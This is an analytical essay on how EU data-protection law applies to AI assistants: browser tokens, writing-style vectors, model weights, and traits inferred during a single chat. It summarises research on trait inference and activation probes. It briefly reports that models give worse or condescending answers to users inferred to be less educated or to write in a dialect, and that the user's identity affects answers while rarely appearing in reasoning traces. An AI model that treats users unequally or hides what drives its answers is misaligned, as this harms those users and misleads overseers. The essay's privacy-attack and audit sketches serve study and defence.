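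Regulators have begun to apply the general duties to chatbots. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not established a proper legal basis, had not informed users adequately and could not check their age effectively. Replika keeps a continuing relationship with each user, so the decision is a warning to any provider that turns on memory before establishing a legal basis. But Replika's users have accounts, and the case did not test whether recognising a browser is enough for data-protection law to apply.

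The Belgian authority has also ordered a chatbot app to comply with the GDPR (Autorité de protection des données, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*). For a company whose assistant has memory, such an order could be more disruptive than a fine, since the company might have to rebuild how the assistant stores and retrieves notes.

Regulators do much of their work without formal penalties. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of supervising AI, during which the regulator made recommendations to the organisations it dealt with. Its observations concern transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. 7f3a's provider would face largely the same duties.

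## Whether a model or vector without identifiers singles anyone out

A provider that found these duties too burdensome might try to drop the token but keep the personalised answers. It could recognise Anna Novak by the way she writes, leave her notes on her own laptop, or train a model on her chats and keep only the model. Its database would then contain no name, cookie or account number, but the provider might still be able to tell her apart from other people.

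### Recognising a user by writing style

With a style vector, the provider would find Anna's notes by comparing her new messages with a stored numerical description of her writing. The best guide to how European regulators would see this is the EDPB's draft guidelines, which discuss device fingerprints. They describe a website that recognises visitors by their combination of browser, operating system, screen resolution and time zone, and follows them across visits. In the Board's advertising example, both the raw combination and the pseudonym computed from it allow identification. Anna's spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases correspond to the browser settings, and the vector corresponds to the pseudonym. The Board also counts behavioural attributes among those that can identify someone, and one of its examples is "the one with the northern accent", which is the closest equivalent in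 speech to a writing style.

On this reasoning, a vector that the provider uses to find Anna's notes is an identifier. The main difference from a cookie, which either matches or doesn't, is that every vector match is a guess, because two texts by Anna produce slightly different vectors.

Matching a visitor's text to a stored vector has to be very accurate to work on a large scale. Suppose the provider stores 100,000 vectors, and a stranger's text wrongly matches any given vector once in 10,000 comparisons. Each new visitor would then match about ten other people's profiles. To limit wrong matches to about one visit in a hundred, the provider would need an error rate of about one in ten million comparisons.

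The Reddit experiments by Lermen and colleagues give some idea of how well software can link separate sessions. The software linked between a few per cent and almost half of users, depending on how many films they had mentioned, but it relied on what people wrote about, so the results are weak evidence about style alone. Linking might work better on conversations with an assistant, because people tell it about their health and money at length. It might also work worse, because many prompts are only a few words long and others are mostly pasted emails or code. The provider could measure this on its own users, and the legal answer would partly depend on the result.

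A low success rate would not necessarily take the system outside the GDPR. Under the Board's draft, a technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data and the holder doesn't treat the parts separately, the whole dataset counts as personal. So if the software recognised only the 5% of users with the most distinctive style, the provider could not call the entire store anonymous. The provider would also know which matches to trust, because the software measures how close each one is. If the software mistook a stranger with a similar writing style for Anna, it would give the stranger answers based on Anna's pregnancy. That would be a security failure, and it would not justify exempting the provider.

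The vector could be subject to stricter rules than the cookie it replaced. The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes data derived by technical means from a person's behavioural characteristics, if the data allow that person to be uniquely identified. Using such data to uniquely identify someone falls under Article 9, which also protects health data. It is debatable whether writing style is distinctive enough to qualify, but a provider that advertised the accuracy of its vectors would weaken its own case that it is not.

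### Notes kept only on the user's device

If Anna's laptop stores the notes and sends the relevant ones with each message, the provider still uses them to write its reply. The GDPR sets no minimum storage time, so using a note for two seconds is processing. If the laptop sends the same forty notes on every visit, the provider could also recognise the combination as a fingerprint, without a token, even though many other users are in debt and probably pregnant.

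An assistant that runs entirely on the laptop is a harder case. According to the EDPB's draft, there is no need to assess whether data are anonymous for a company that cannot access them, has no meaningful connection to anyone who can, and is unlikely to receive them. The assistant's developer seems to fit this description.

But in a footnote to that paragraph, the Board adds that a company can be a joint controller without access to the data if it helps decide why and how the processing happens. The Board cites *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), in which a German education company ran a Facebook page and received only anonymous statistics about its visitors. The Court of Justice held the company jointly responsible with Facebook, partly because it chose the criteria for those statistics. The developer of Anna's assistant arguably decides more than that company did. Its software turns questions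 about nausea into the note "probably pregnant", and the developer can change what the software records with the next update.

One weakness of the comparison is that Facebook held the visitors' data and was plainly a controller, whereas only Anna holds the notes on her laptop. The GDPR does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, and a company that sells diaries isn't responsible for what people write in them. Under Recital 18, the regulation still covers controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing, but the recital doesn't explain when a software developer is a controller. Recital 78 merely encourages developers to take data protection into account when designing their products.

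Responsibility should probably depend on whose purposes the notes serve. If the software on the laptop also used them to choose adverts, the developer would be using Anna's device for its own business, and the case for holding it responsible would be strong. If Anna downloaded an open model and wrote her own memory program, no company would be responsible. A commercial assistant that uses the notes only to improve its answers falls between these cases, and *Wirtschaftsakademie* does not settle whether its developer is responsible.

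If there is no controller, nobody has a duty to give Anna access to the notes or secure them adequately. She may not need a right of access if the software lets her open and delete the file. If it hides the notes, as Bing once hid its inferred profiles, she could have less control over them than over notes on a server. Her partner could still borrow the laptop. If the laptop backed the file up to the developer's servers in readable form, the developer would again hold an ordinary profile.

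### A mathematical test for singling out

Model weights are harder to assess because they contain no row that belongs to Anna, so we can't check them for unique records as we would a table. In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2020) offer a test that works for anything computed from a dataset, including a trained model.

They model a dataset as $n$ rows, one for each person, drawn independently from the same population. A *mechanism* takes the dataset and publishes something, such as a table, a few statistics or a set of weights. An attacker sees only the publication and writes a *predicate*, a condition that each row either meets or doesn't, such as "born on 1 January". The predicate *isolates* a row if that row is the only one in the dataset that meets it. The attacker may not refer to a row's position, so "the seventh row" does not count.

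It might seem that a safe mechanism should make isolation impossible, but nobody can achieve that, because an attacker can isolate someone by luck. The *weight* $w$ of a predicate is the probability that a random member of the population meets it. If the attacker chooses the predicate without seeing the publication, the probability that it isolates a row is

$$B(n,w) = n \cdot w \cdot (1-w)^{n-1}$$

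There are $n$ people who could be the one match. For each of them, $w$ is the chance of meeting the condition, and $(1-w)^{n-1}$ is the chance that none of the others do. For 365 people and the condition "born on 1 January", if birthdays are spread evenly over the year, this gives

$$365 \times \frac{1}{365} \times \left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{364} \approx 0.37$$

On average, one person in such a group has that birthday. In about 37% of groups nobody does, in another 37% exactly one person does, and in the remaining 26% two or more do. When a condition fits one person in $n$, the chance of exactly one match among $n$ people is close to $1/e$, or about 37%, almost regardless of $n$, and no other weight gives a blind guess a better chance. A rule that prohibited isolation would therefore forbid every publication, and *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) points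 out that even a mechanism that publishes nothing would break it.

Cohen and Nissim therefore compare the attacker with someone who guesses blindly using predicates of similar weight. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) gives "woman and over 60 years old" as an example of a high-weight predicate. Cohen and Nissim's own example, a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March, has a very low weight. If a predicate fits one person in a million, a blind guess isolates someone in a group of 365 only about 0.04% of the time. An attacker who succeeded 10% of the time must have learned something from the publication, even though 10% is well below 37%.

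In the formal definition, a mechanism is secure against predicate singling out if, for every attacker and every population,

$$\Pr[\text{attacker isolates a row}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{baseline} + \delta$$

The baseline is the best result a blind guesser could achieve with predicates of the permitted weight, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small allowances. In the strict version, $\varepsilon$ is zero and $\delta$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. The most important predicates are those whose weight is so small that they probably fit only one person in the whole population. Without the condition on weight, a mechanism that published the first person's complete record 20% of the time would satisfy the definition, since 20% is less than 37%.

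### k-anonymity, differential privacy and combined releases

*k-anonymity* is a common way to prepare a table for release. The publisher removes or blurs details until every row looks the same as at least $k-1$ others. For example, a birth year of 1972 becomes 1970 to 1975, and postcode 91015 becomes 91010 to 91019. The Article 29 Working Party concluded in its 2014 opinion that this removes the risk of singling out.

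Cohen and Nissim show that grouping people in a published table often doesn't prevent an attacker from singling one of them out. Suppose a table describes a group of five people in such detail that hardly anyone else in the population fits the description, but leaves out their exact birthdays. The attacker takes the group's description and adds "born in the first 73 days of the year", which fits about one person in five. The chance that exactly one of the five fits is $5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4$, or about 41%. Someone who hadn't seen the table would almost never single a person out with a description this rare.

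Some versions of k-anonymity are worse. If a table gives a group's salaries as €41,237 to €58,904, both ends of the range are real people's salaries, and "earns €41,237" may well isolate one of them with certainty.

An attacker with a 41% chance of being right hasn't found anyone and doesn't know whether the attack has worked. This might not count as identification under the EDPB's draft, which requires enough confidence to treat someone differently. Cohen and Nissim make the narrower claim that a technique which fails their test can't guarantee anonymity for every dataset. They also point out that isolating a record can be a first step towards linking it to other information or targeting the person.

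*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can change what a mechanism publishes, usually by adding random noise. For any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person's row, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, a result that had a 10% chance with one version of Anna's row could have at most about an 11% chance with another. Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy protects against predicate singling out. To single someone out, an attacker needs a predicate that fits the dataset much better than it fits the population, and a mechanism that hardly depends on any one row can't supply it. The Working Party had said only that singling out "may not" remain a risk with differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim are more favourable to differential privacy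 than the Working Party was, and less favourable to k-anonymity.

Their test has a serious weakness when someone publishes more than one result. A single exact count passes it, but suppose an attacker asks a provider for many counts of its 365 users. The answers show that one user was born on 1 January, that one was born on 1 January and is in debt, and that none was born on 1 January and lives alone. Each answer adds a fact about the same person, and after twenty independent traits that each apply to half the population, the description fits fewer than one person in a million. If the first count isn't one, the attacker can try another date. Hiding small counts doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can combine each question with a condition that half the users meet and compare the totals.

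Cohen and Nissim also construct two publications that are each secure alone but together reveal a complete row, because one contains an encrypted record and the other contains the key. This example is contrived, but attacks that combine counts are a practical danger. *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation* (Altman, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a commercial privacy tool that the French authority had certified as delivering "GDPR-level anonymity". Researchers later showed that the tool was vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the underlying data.

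Differential privacy handles repeated releases better than Cohen and Nissim's test, because its privacy-loss limits add up predictably. Two releases with $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.3. Cohen and Nissim therefore recommend using their test to rule techniques out, but consider it insufficient for approving them.

### What the test leaves out for a live user

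Predicate singling out is about an outsider who tries to learn something from a publication, but the provider of 7f3a's assistant already holds the notes, has published nothing, and can correctly pick out "the browser with token 7f3a" every time. It could train its model with differential privacy and pass Cohen and Nissim's test, so that the weights revealed almost nothing about Anna. The service would still recognise her if the provider ran the same token database next to the model.

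The test also doesn't depend on whether anyone can contact the person described. An attacker succeeds by finding a description that matches only one row of the data, even with no way to reach that person. An assistant is already in contact with the user, so it can leave soft cheese out of its suggestions based on a description that fits thousands of people.

The review article *Anonymization* describes a more general mismatch between research on differential privacy, which mostly treats privacy as a property of the mechanism, and the law, where anonymity is a property of the data and often depends on the context. A table that fails the mathematical test might still be legally anonymous in a locked research room if nobody there could link it to anyone.

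Some of the assumptions are also unrealistic for chats. Cohen and Nissim assume that rows are independent, but Anna's chats and her partner's may describe the same household. They allow only one row per person. If a developer applies differential privacy to individual messages, the guarantee may be weak for a user who has sent five hundred.

### Whether weights contain personal data

The legal question about a model's weights is whether they contain personal data at all. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that they do not.

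The argument starts from how a language model handles text. Software first splits the text into fragments called tokens (unrelated to browser tokens), most of them shorter than a word. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", and in some contexts does so more often than "he", which would make the German word *Mühe* (effort). The authority regards this as a fact about language and not about Mia Müller. In the Court of Justice's cases, IP addresses, vehicle numbers and exam answers all pointed to a particular person or to something connected with them. Weights have no such function, so in the authority's view they don't "relate" to anyone, and it doesn't matter what means a company has of identifying people.

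Storing a model would then not be processing under the GDPR. Anna could ask for access to her messages and the assistant's answers, or for their deletion, but she could demand nothing about the weights. If a developer had trained a model unlawfully, another company could still use it lawfully.

The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but argued that a plausible sentence about Mia Müller doesn't prove that the model memorised it, because the model might have produced it by chance. To check, an attacker needs the training data, which developers seldom publish in full. The authority also thought that extraction attacks could require disproportionate effort and might be illegal, in which case they would not be means "reasonably likely to be used".

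The point about chance is a good one, but the argument from fragments would also imply that an ordinary text file can't contain personal data. The letter M contains no information about Mia Müller, yet a file made up of letters can contain her medical history. The test should be whether someone can get the information back out. The authority correctly answers that training, unlike encryption, has no key that restores the whole training set, but a model can reveal something about one person without returning the whole set.

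The law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position in the same month. In its view, a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorised because they occurred often in training. It treats these data as pseudonymous, with the prompt as the key. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application.

The EDPB (2024) reached a different conclusion from Hamburg's in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice. By the same logic, a small separate model that the provider trained on Anna's chats to write like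 her would also be personal data.

For other models, the EDPB set a two-part test. The likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both parts must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. The Board accepted that models don't usually contain records that anyone could isolate or link, but it considered them very likely to need a thorough assessment because people can still infer information from the models.

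An authority might expect stronger evidence of anonymity for a model open to the public than for one that only a company's employees can use. Relevant evidence includes how the developer chose and filtered the training data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attacks. But passing a test shows only that the model can resist that type of attack. If a developer can't document its claim of anonymity, an authority may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

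This approach is more convincing than Hamburg's, but the standard is very high. A developer that trains on the chats of a million users would have to show that the risk is insignificant for each of them, including a user who pasted the same unusual letter into fifty conversations. A small model trained on carefully filtered data might meet the standard, but a large general model probably could not without strong protection during training.

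The Opinion did not end the dispute in Germany. In July 2025 the federal data-protection authority (BfDI, 2025) stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data, and opened a consultation on what to do about it. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) presents the authority's analysis of 30 responses, more than half of them from business. One sixth of the respondents thought that language models are always anonymous, which conflicts with the Board's Opinion, according to the presentation. Another sixth thought they never are, and two thirds wanted to assess the risk in each case. The risk that someone could extract personal data was described as real or high in 37% of the answers and as low in 27%. These are the opinions of organisations that chose to respond, so they are better evidence of where the disagreement lies than of how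 large the risk is.

Respondents agreed more on what a company can do when someone asks it to delete their data. According to Bortnikov and Gosten, 76% of the answers favoured measures around the model, such as filters that block certain outputs. Respondents thought that finding where a model encodes a person's data is barely possible at present, and that retraining without the data is too expensive. One compared the problem to removing Mickey Mouse from a model, saying that even if a developer deleted every official picture, the model would still learn the character from copies and references.

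In the 2026 draft, the Board kept to its position. It treats a model as a form of aggregated data from which someone can draw conclusions about individuals by prompting it with other information. If such a conclusion is specific and meaningful, the model fails the No Inference criterion.

### Comparing the model with and without one person's data

Models often draw conclusions about people, so the Board needed a way to decide which conclusions count. Its example of the old bank loans assumes that a general pattern stays anonymous even if someone uses it to judge a new person.

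Paragraph 71 of the EDPB's draft turns this idea into a test. Ideally, an assessor traces how someone reached the conclusion. Where that isn't possible, as with an opaque model, the assessor can compare two versions, one made from the full dataset and one from a copy without the person's records. If the conclusion follows only from the first version, it depends on that person's data, and that version relates to them. If it follows equally well from both, it comes from the population at large.

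Suppose a developer trains one model on all its users' chats and another on the same chats without Anna's. Without naming Anna, someone asks both about the woman who works at the only veterinary clinic in a small town. The first model's answer includes the fact that her credit card is over its limit, while the second's contains nothing about her. The first model has therefore revealed something about Anna from its training data. Then a new visitor asks both models for meals that will last till Friday, and both infer that the visitor is short of money. The visitor wasn't in the training set, so this inference isn't evidence that the weights contain personal data.

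The comparison closely resembles differential privacy, which also measures how much a result depends on one person. Differential privacy guarantees a numerical limit on that dependence in advance, for every person and every possible result. The Board's test examines one conclusion about one person, and the draft sets no minimum difference between the two versions. That could matter because training involves chance. If the first model gives Anna's secret in three answers out of a hundred and the second in one, a single pair of training runs may not show whether her chats caused the difference.

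Training a large model a second time to check one person's data would be extremely expensive, and doing it for every user would be impossible. A developer could run the comparison on smaller models, or use differential privacy from the start so that the two versions could differ only slightly. If the original data no longer exist, the Board also lets the holder presume that a conclusion did not rely on them if the holder shows that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge, though others can challenge that presumption.

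Removing a person's records is also harder than deleting an account. In the draft, a record includes everything in the data that the holder knows relates to the same individual, and one piece of information can belong to several people's records. If Anna's partner told the assistant about the pregnancy, the second model would have to be trained without those messages too.

The test also hardly applies to text that can't be traced to anyone. If the first model repeats "my card is over its limit" with no clue to who wrote it, the sentence depends on Anna's data but isn't specific in the Board's sense, because it doesn't relate to an identifiable person. Removing names from the chats is therefore useful, although the surrounding details can still identify someone.

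The comparison protects people whose data went into the model, but it doesn't limit what the model can infer about a stranger from her first few messages.

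## Profiling that lasts only for one conversation

Suppose Anna Novak uses an assistant whose provider stores no token in her browser and deletes the transcript when she closes the window. She asks about nausea, then about safe painkillers, then for cheap dinner ideas, and the model suggests lentils and leaves out soft cheese. For ten minutes the model has treated her as someone who is pregnant and short of money, and no record of this remains afterwards.

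Profiling that lasts only for one conversation is the hardest case for the singling-out test, because there is no file to show, correct or delete. How much it matters depends on how accurately models infer traits of users and whether those inferences change the models' answers.

### Guessing traits from what people write

In 2023 Staab and colleagues used language models to guess personal attributes from people's ordinary writing. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes how the attacker places a person's texts between two pieces of instruction that ask for attributes such as age, location and gender, and the model guesses each one. A provider could run the same request on any chat. In Anna's case, the model adapts to her without anyone requesting a guess.

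For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users directly stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Meta's model Llama 3.3 to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The model's F1 scores, which account for both missed and false matches and have a maximum of 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age.

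The errors followed a pattern. The model misclassified half of the women as men and placed nobody aged 45 or over in the correct age group. It mistook about half of the Pakistani users for other nationalities, often American or British. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's written explanations and found that it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people.

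The first 5% of a history already contained most of the signal about country and gender. But the donors had sent an average of roughly a thousand messages each, so 5% could mean fifty messages, which is more than most people type in one sitting.

Single conversations seem to reveal much less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used PRISM, a collection of real chats whose participants had answered a survey about themselves. When the researchers asked the language model Kimi to guess participants' education, it scored 33.0 out of 100, whereas always naming the most common group would have scored 59.7. Kimi also scored slightly below that baseline on age, and beat it only on gender and English proficiency.

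An ordinary chat about football or tax may therefore reveal little about who is typing. Anna's questions about nausea and safe painkillers, however, are strong clues. They can still mislead, since someone asking on behalf of a friend may get the same dinner ideas.

### Looking for the guess inside the model

An assistant's assumptions about a user are seldom explicit in its replies, so researchers look for signs of them in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a user's trait from those numbers.

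Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had two language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They fed the conversations to a version of Llama 2 and trained probes to predict each trait from its activations. The best probes identified the four traits with 94% to 98% accuracy. The researchers then shifted the activations towards a different trait to see whether the answers changed. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that no direct flights were available.

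The accuracy figures are weak evidence. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without any activations, and it did almost as well as the probes, at 92% to 98%. The imaginary users' wording had revealed their attributes. Garg points out that the model may still form a picture of its user, but the probe scores can't establish that it does. This criticism doesn't apply to the Hawaii result, which concerns what happens when the activations change. That result shows that the model can respond to such a signal in its activations, but not that an ordinary chat produces one.

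Later researchers tried to use text closer to ordinary chats. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), trained probes on short user introductions and added a "no information" category so that probes did not always have to pick a group. Holmov, Huang and colleagues, in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), used real conversations and three small open models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions about the user and treated the answers as the model's predictions. Probes trained on artificial introductions scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar text but only 0.39 to 0.43 at recovering the models' predictions in real chats. Probes trained on real chats scored about 0.7.

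Holmov and colleagues also learned where to edit the activations to change the model's guess about a user. In Llama 3.1, their edits switched 78% of the model's answers to the chosen value, compared with 21% for a more direct edit and 13% for a random one. In one example, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low made the travel suggestions cheaper.

A model's guess about a user can differ from both the truth and the model's answer to a direct question. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, asked Llama 3.1 to write an obituary or a Wikipedia fact box for the user and recorded the gender it used. They also trained a decoder model to read the user's traits from Llama's activations. On real chats, the decoder matched the gender in those texts 73% of the time, but the user's actual gender only 61% of the time. Asking Llama directly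 gave the actual gender 56% of the time.

The clearest example from a leading model of 2026 is in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model trained to put another model's activations into words. The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 included user traits, such as gender and occupation, that could be inferred from the context. An early version of Opus 4.6 had once replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it began to reply. Faulty training data caused this bug, but the model had still changed its answer because of a trait it inferred within one conversation.

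### Different answers for people who write differently

Other researchers compare models' answers instead of examining their activations. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which people judge the same content in two forms of speech. They presented models with text in African American English and in standard English. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), the models linked the dialect with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The associations were more favourable when the text named the race openly. Training on human feedback widened this gap, because it hid the models' open racism but left the underlying associations in place.

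Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 performed worse for users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. The models repeated more misconceptions to these users, and withheld information and sounded condescending more often. The biographies stated the users' traits, so the models did not have to infer them.

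Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, avoided this problem by varying only how people wrote. They made 190,911 variants of real writing requests at different levels of English and sent them to 34 open-weight models. The quality of the responses differed substantially between the least and the most fluent versions. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetoric of the requests, but not their spelling mistakes. This suggests a simpler explanation for some unequal treatment, which is that a model may write a plainer letter because the request was plain, without inferring anything about the person who sent it.

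Few of these findings have clear counterparts on models from 2026. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, tested 24 models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, but they gave the models the user's name and email address. When the user was a well-known Anthropic researcher, 22 of the 24 reported less confidence in predictions about their own behaviour than they did for ordinary users. This shows that current models adjust to who is asking, but giving them the user's identity is almost the opposite of Anna's situation. The experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues used models that are now more than two years old. Newer models probably infer traits at least as well, but the evidence that an inferred trait leads to a worse answer for an unnamed user still comes mainly from older ones.

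### A conversation with one participant

The EDPB's definition of identification covers Anna only if the provider can distinguish her from others in a given context. She is the only user in her chat, so whether the definition covers her depends on what counts as the context.

If the context is the whole service, every user is singled out. The provider may be running a hundred thousand conversations at once, and its server has to keep them apart to send each reply to the right browser. Anna gets a lentil recipe while someone else gets one for steak. This is the session type of identification in Purtova's typology. The identification in the Board's street-camera example also happens live and does not depend on a recording.

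The information must also relate to the person, which counters the objection that this reading covers every website, even one that only sends out weather forecasts. A guess that Anna is pregnant is plainly about her, while a forecast for Paris that anyone can request reveals very little about the visitor.

Article 9 of the GDPR creates a more serious difficulty. If the guess is health data about an identified person, the provider might need Anna's explicit consent before its model could take a possible pregnancy into account when recommending a painkiller. A model that ignored the clue until she consented could harm her. But the same problem would arise if she had signed in under her full name, so it is a reason to reconsider how Article 9 treats inferences rather than to call her unidentified.

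If the model's context contains only the current conversation, the model singles nobody out. It has no access to other chats, so it can't compare the user with anyone else. A stranger who typed the same messages would get the same answers, apart from random variation in the model's output. On this view, the model only classifies the user as the kind of person who asks such questions. A profile stored under an identifier is different, because a user with such a profile and a stranger can type identical words and get different replies.

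This argument is strong for Anna's first message but weak for her tenth. By then, she and a newcomer could both type "cheap dinner ideas" and receive different lists, because the software sends her nine earlier messages to the model along with the new one. The transcript affects her answers within one conversation, just as the stored notes affect them between conversations.

The second reading also has the strange consequence that, if everyone else left the street in the Board's example, the person in the black suit with the dog would stop being identified just when the camera could follow them most easily, because identification would require other people in view. A caller who gives no name to a helpline is also the only person on the line, yet the operator can treat this caller differently from the previous one.

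The first reading therefore fits the draft better. The session distinguishes Anna, and the guesses are information about her. But this conclusion depends on the wide view of identification, which the Court of Justice has not confirmed. On the narrow view, Anna is identifiable only if the provider could realistically learn her name before it deletes everything, for instance from her IP address or something she types. Ten minutes leaves little time for that, though software can now search for a name quickly and cheaply.

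The dispute mainly concerns people who are not signed in. Someone who opens a temporary chat while signed in is still using an account, so the provider can usually identify them on either view.

### Whether a few seconds of computation counts

If Anna is identifiable, answering her counts as processing personal data. Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, and lists consultation and use alongside storage. In *Bridges*, the High Court found that the police software processed personal data even though it discarded unmatched faces almost at once.

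It is less clear whether the guess is a separate piece of data. The model may produce nothing but activations between Anna's message and the reply, and nobody looks at them. A regulator could not rely on a probe's accuracy to prove that a guess exists if the wording of her message alone predicted the trait equally well. Experiments that edit the activations would be better evidence.

The regulator could often avoid the question, because Anna's messages and the reply are both text about her. A reply that begins "since you may be pregnant" contains information about her health, regardless of how the model produced it. If the model silently leaves out soft cheese, that is harder to prove, because the reply looks like any other list of dinners.

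The right of access has some use while the chat is open. The provider could show Anna what the model seems to have inferred about her, but a printout of the activations would not be enough, because the GDPR requires information in an intelligible form. Once the provider has deleted everything, it can only reply that it holds nothing. Requiring it to keep these inferences for later disclosure would create the profile that users may want to avoid.

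California's Act takes the same approach. It does not require a business to keep information it would not ordinarily retain. It also counts "short-term, transient use" of personal information as a business purpose, provided the business does not build a profile or alter the consumer's experience outside the current interaction. An assistant that retains nothing after a conversation comes close to the kind of use the legislature had in mind.

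The guess is erased when the chat window closes. Erasing it during the chat would achieve little, because it would come back in the next reply, just as a deleted note can return if its source chats remain. Anna would have to remove her questions about nausea or start a new chat.

She could, however, save a copy of the conversation and submit it later. If the provider still ran the same model, the model would probably produce much the same assumptions, and an expert could examine them. The provider's duties on legal basis, notice and fairness apply even if it keeps no file.

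### Showing users what the model assumes

Chen and colleagues used their probes to build a dashboard beside the chat window. It showed the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each. Users could set a value, such as "male", and the software would rewrite the answer.

They tried it with 19 people, who asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each participant used an ordinary chat window, one with the display, and one with both the display and the controls. After six turns, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

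Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.11 out of 7), and nearly half found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got eight days after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three found that answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male. But five were uncomfortable seeing the model's inferences about them, and seven worried about their privacy.

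This is encouraging, but most participants were students or researchers, and the trial did not measure whether anyone got better advice. It also used a single model from 2023.

Accuracy is a bigger problem for a real product. The display works as intended if it correctly reports a mistaken inference the model has made about Anna, but it misleads her if it misreports what the model has inferred. It might show that the model has assumed nothing about her health when such an assumption has led it to drop soft cheese from the list. The output of the decoder built by Choi and colleagues was inconsistent with the model's behaviour in about a quarter of cases, and the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced often contained invented details. The controls are imprecise too. When Holmov and colleagues edited one trait in Llama 3.1, an average of 37% of the model's answers about other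 traits also changed.

Reading the model's written reasoning is an unreliable alternative. Zhong and colleagues found that the user's identity appeared in under 3% of reasoning traces from the latest GPT and Claude models, even though it affected the models' answers.

A display also puts into words something that existed only as numbers. If the display showed "probably pregnant", Anna's partner could read it over her shoulder. The provider could reduce this risk by showing sensitive estimates only when the user asks for them.

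Users can try to hide the clues instead, but the available tools mostly look for explicit details such as names and cities. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), they are not very effective against indirect clues, such as a landmark that reveals the city. No tool could remove the clue from a question about nausea and keep the question, because the topic itself is the clue.

### Comparing answers across groups

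An auditor can look for unequal treatment without any information about real users. The auditor writes the same questions in several ways, for example in standard English and in a dialect, sends each version to the assistant and compares the replies. The matched-guise experiments work this way, and Zhou and colleagues have shown that researchers can do it on a very large scale.

Suppose an assistant makes a serious error in 4% of its answers to people who write in standard English and 6% of its answers to people who write in a dialect. As with the loan model, no individual user could notice the difference. An auditor who asked 1,000 questions in each version could barely distinguish the gap from chance, while 10,000 would leave little doubt. The result would be the same whether the model had made a guess about the user or only mirrored the style of the question, and whether or not the law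 regarded the users as identifiable.

Audits have their own weaknesses. The auditor has to choose the groups in advance, and the failure of the probes trained on artificial introductions suggests that artificial questions may not affect a model the way real chats do. Someone also has to decide which differences are unfair, because a simpler explanation may be a good answer for a child, while a shorter one for a woman usually isn't. The experiments on dialect and fluency measured the problem but didn't test whether an audit leads a provider to fix it.

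A display could warn Anna during the chat that the model has assumed she is pregnant, provided its reading of the model was accurate. An audit could show that people who write as she does get worse answers, but not whether hers were worse.
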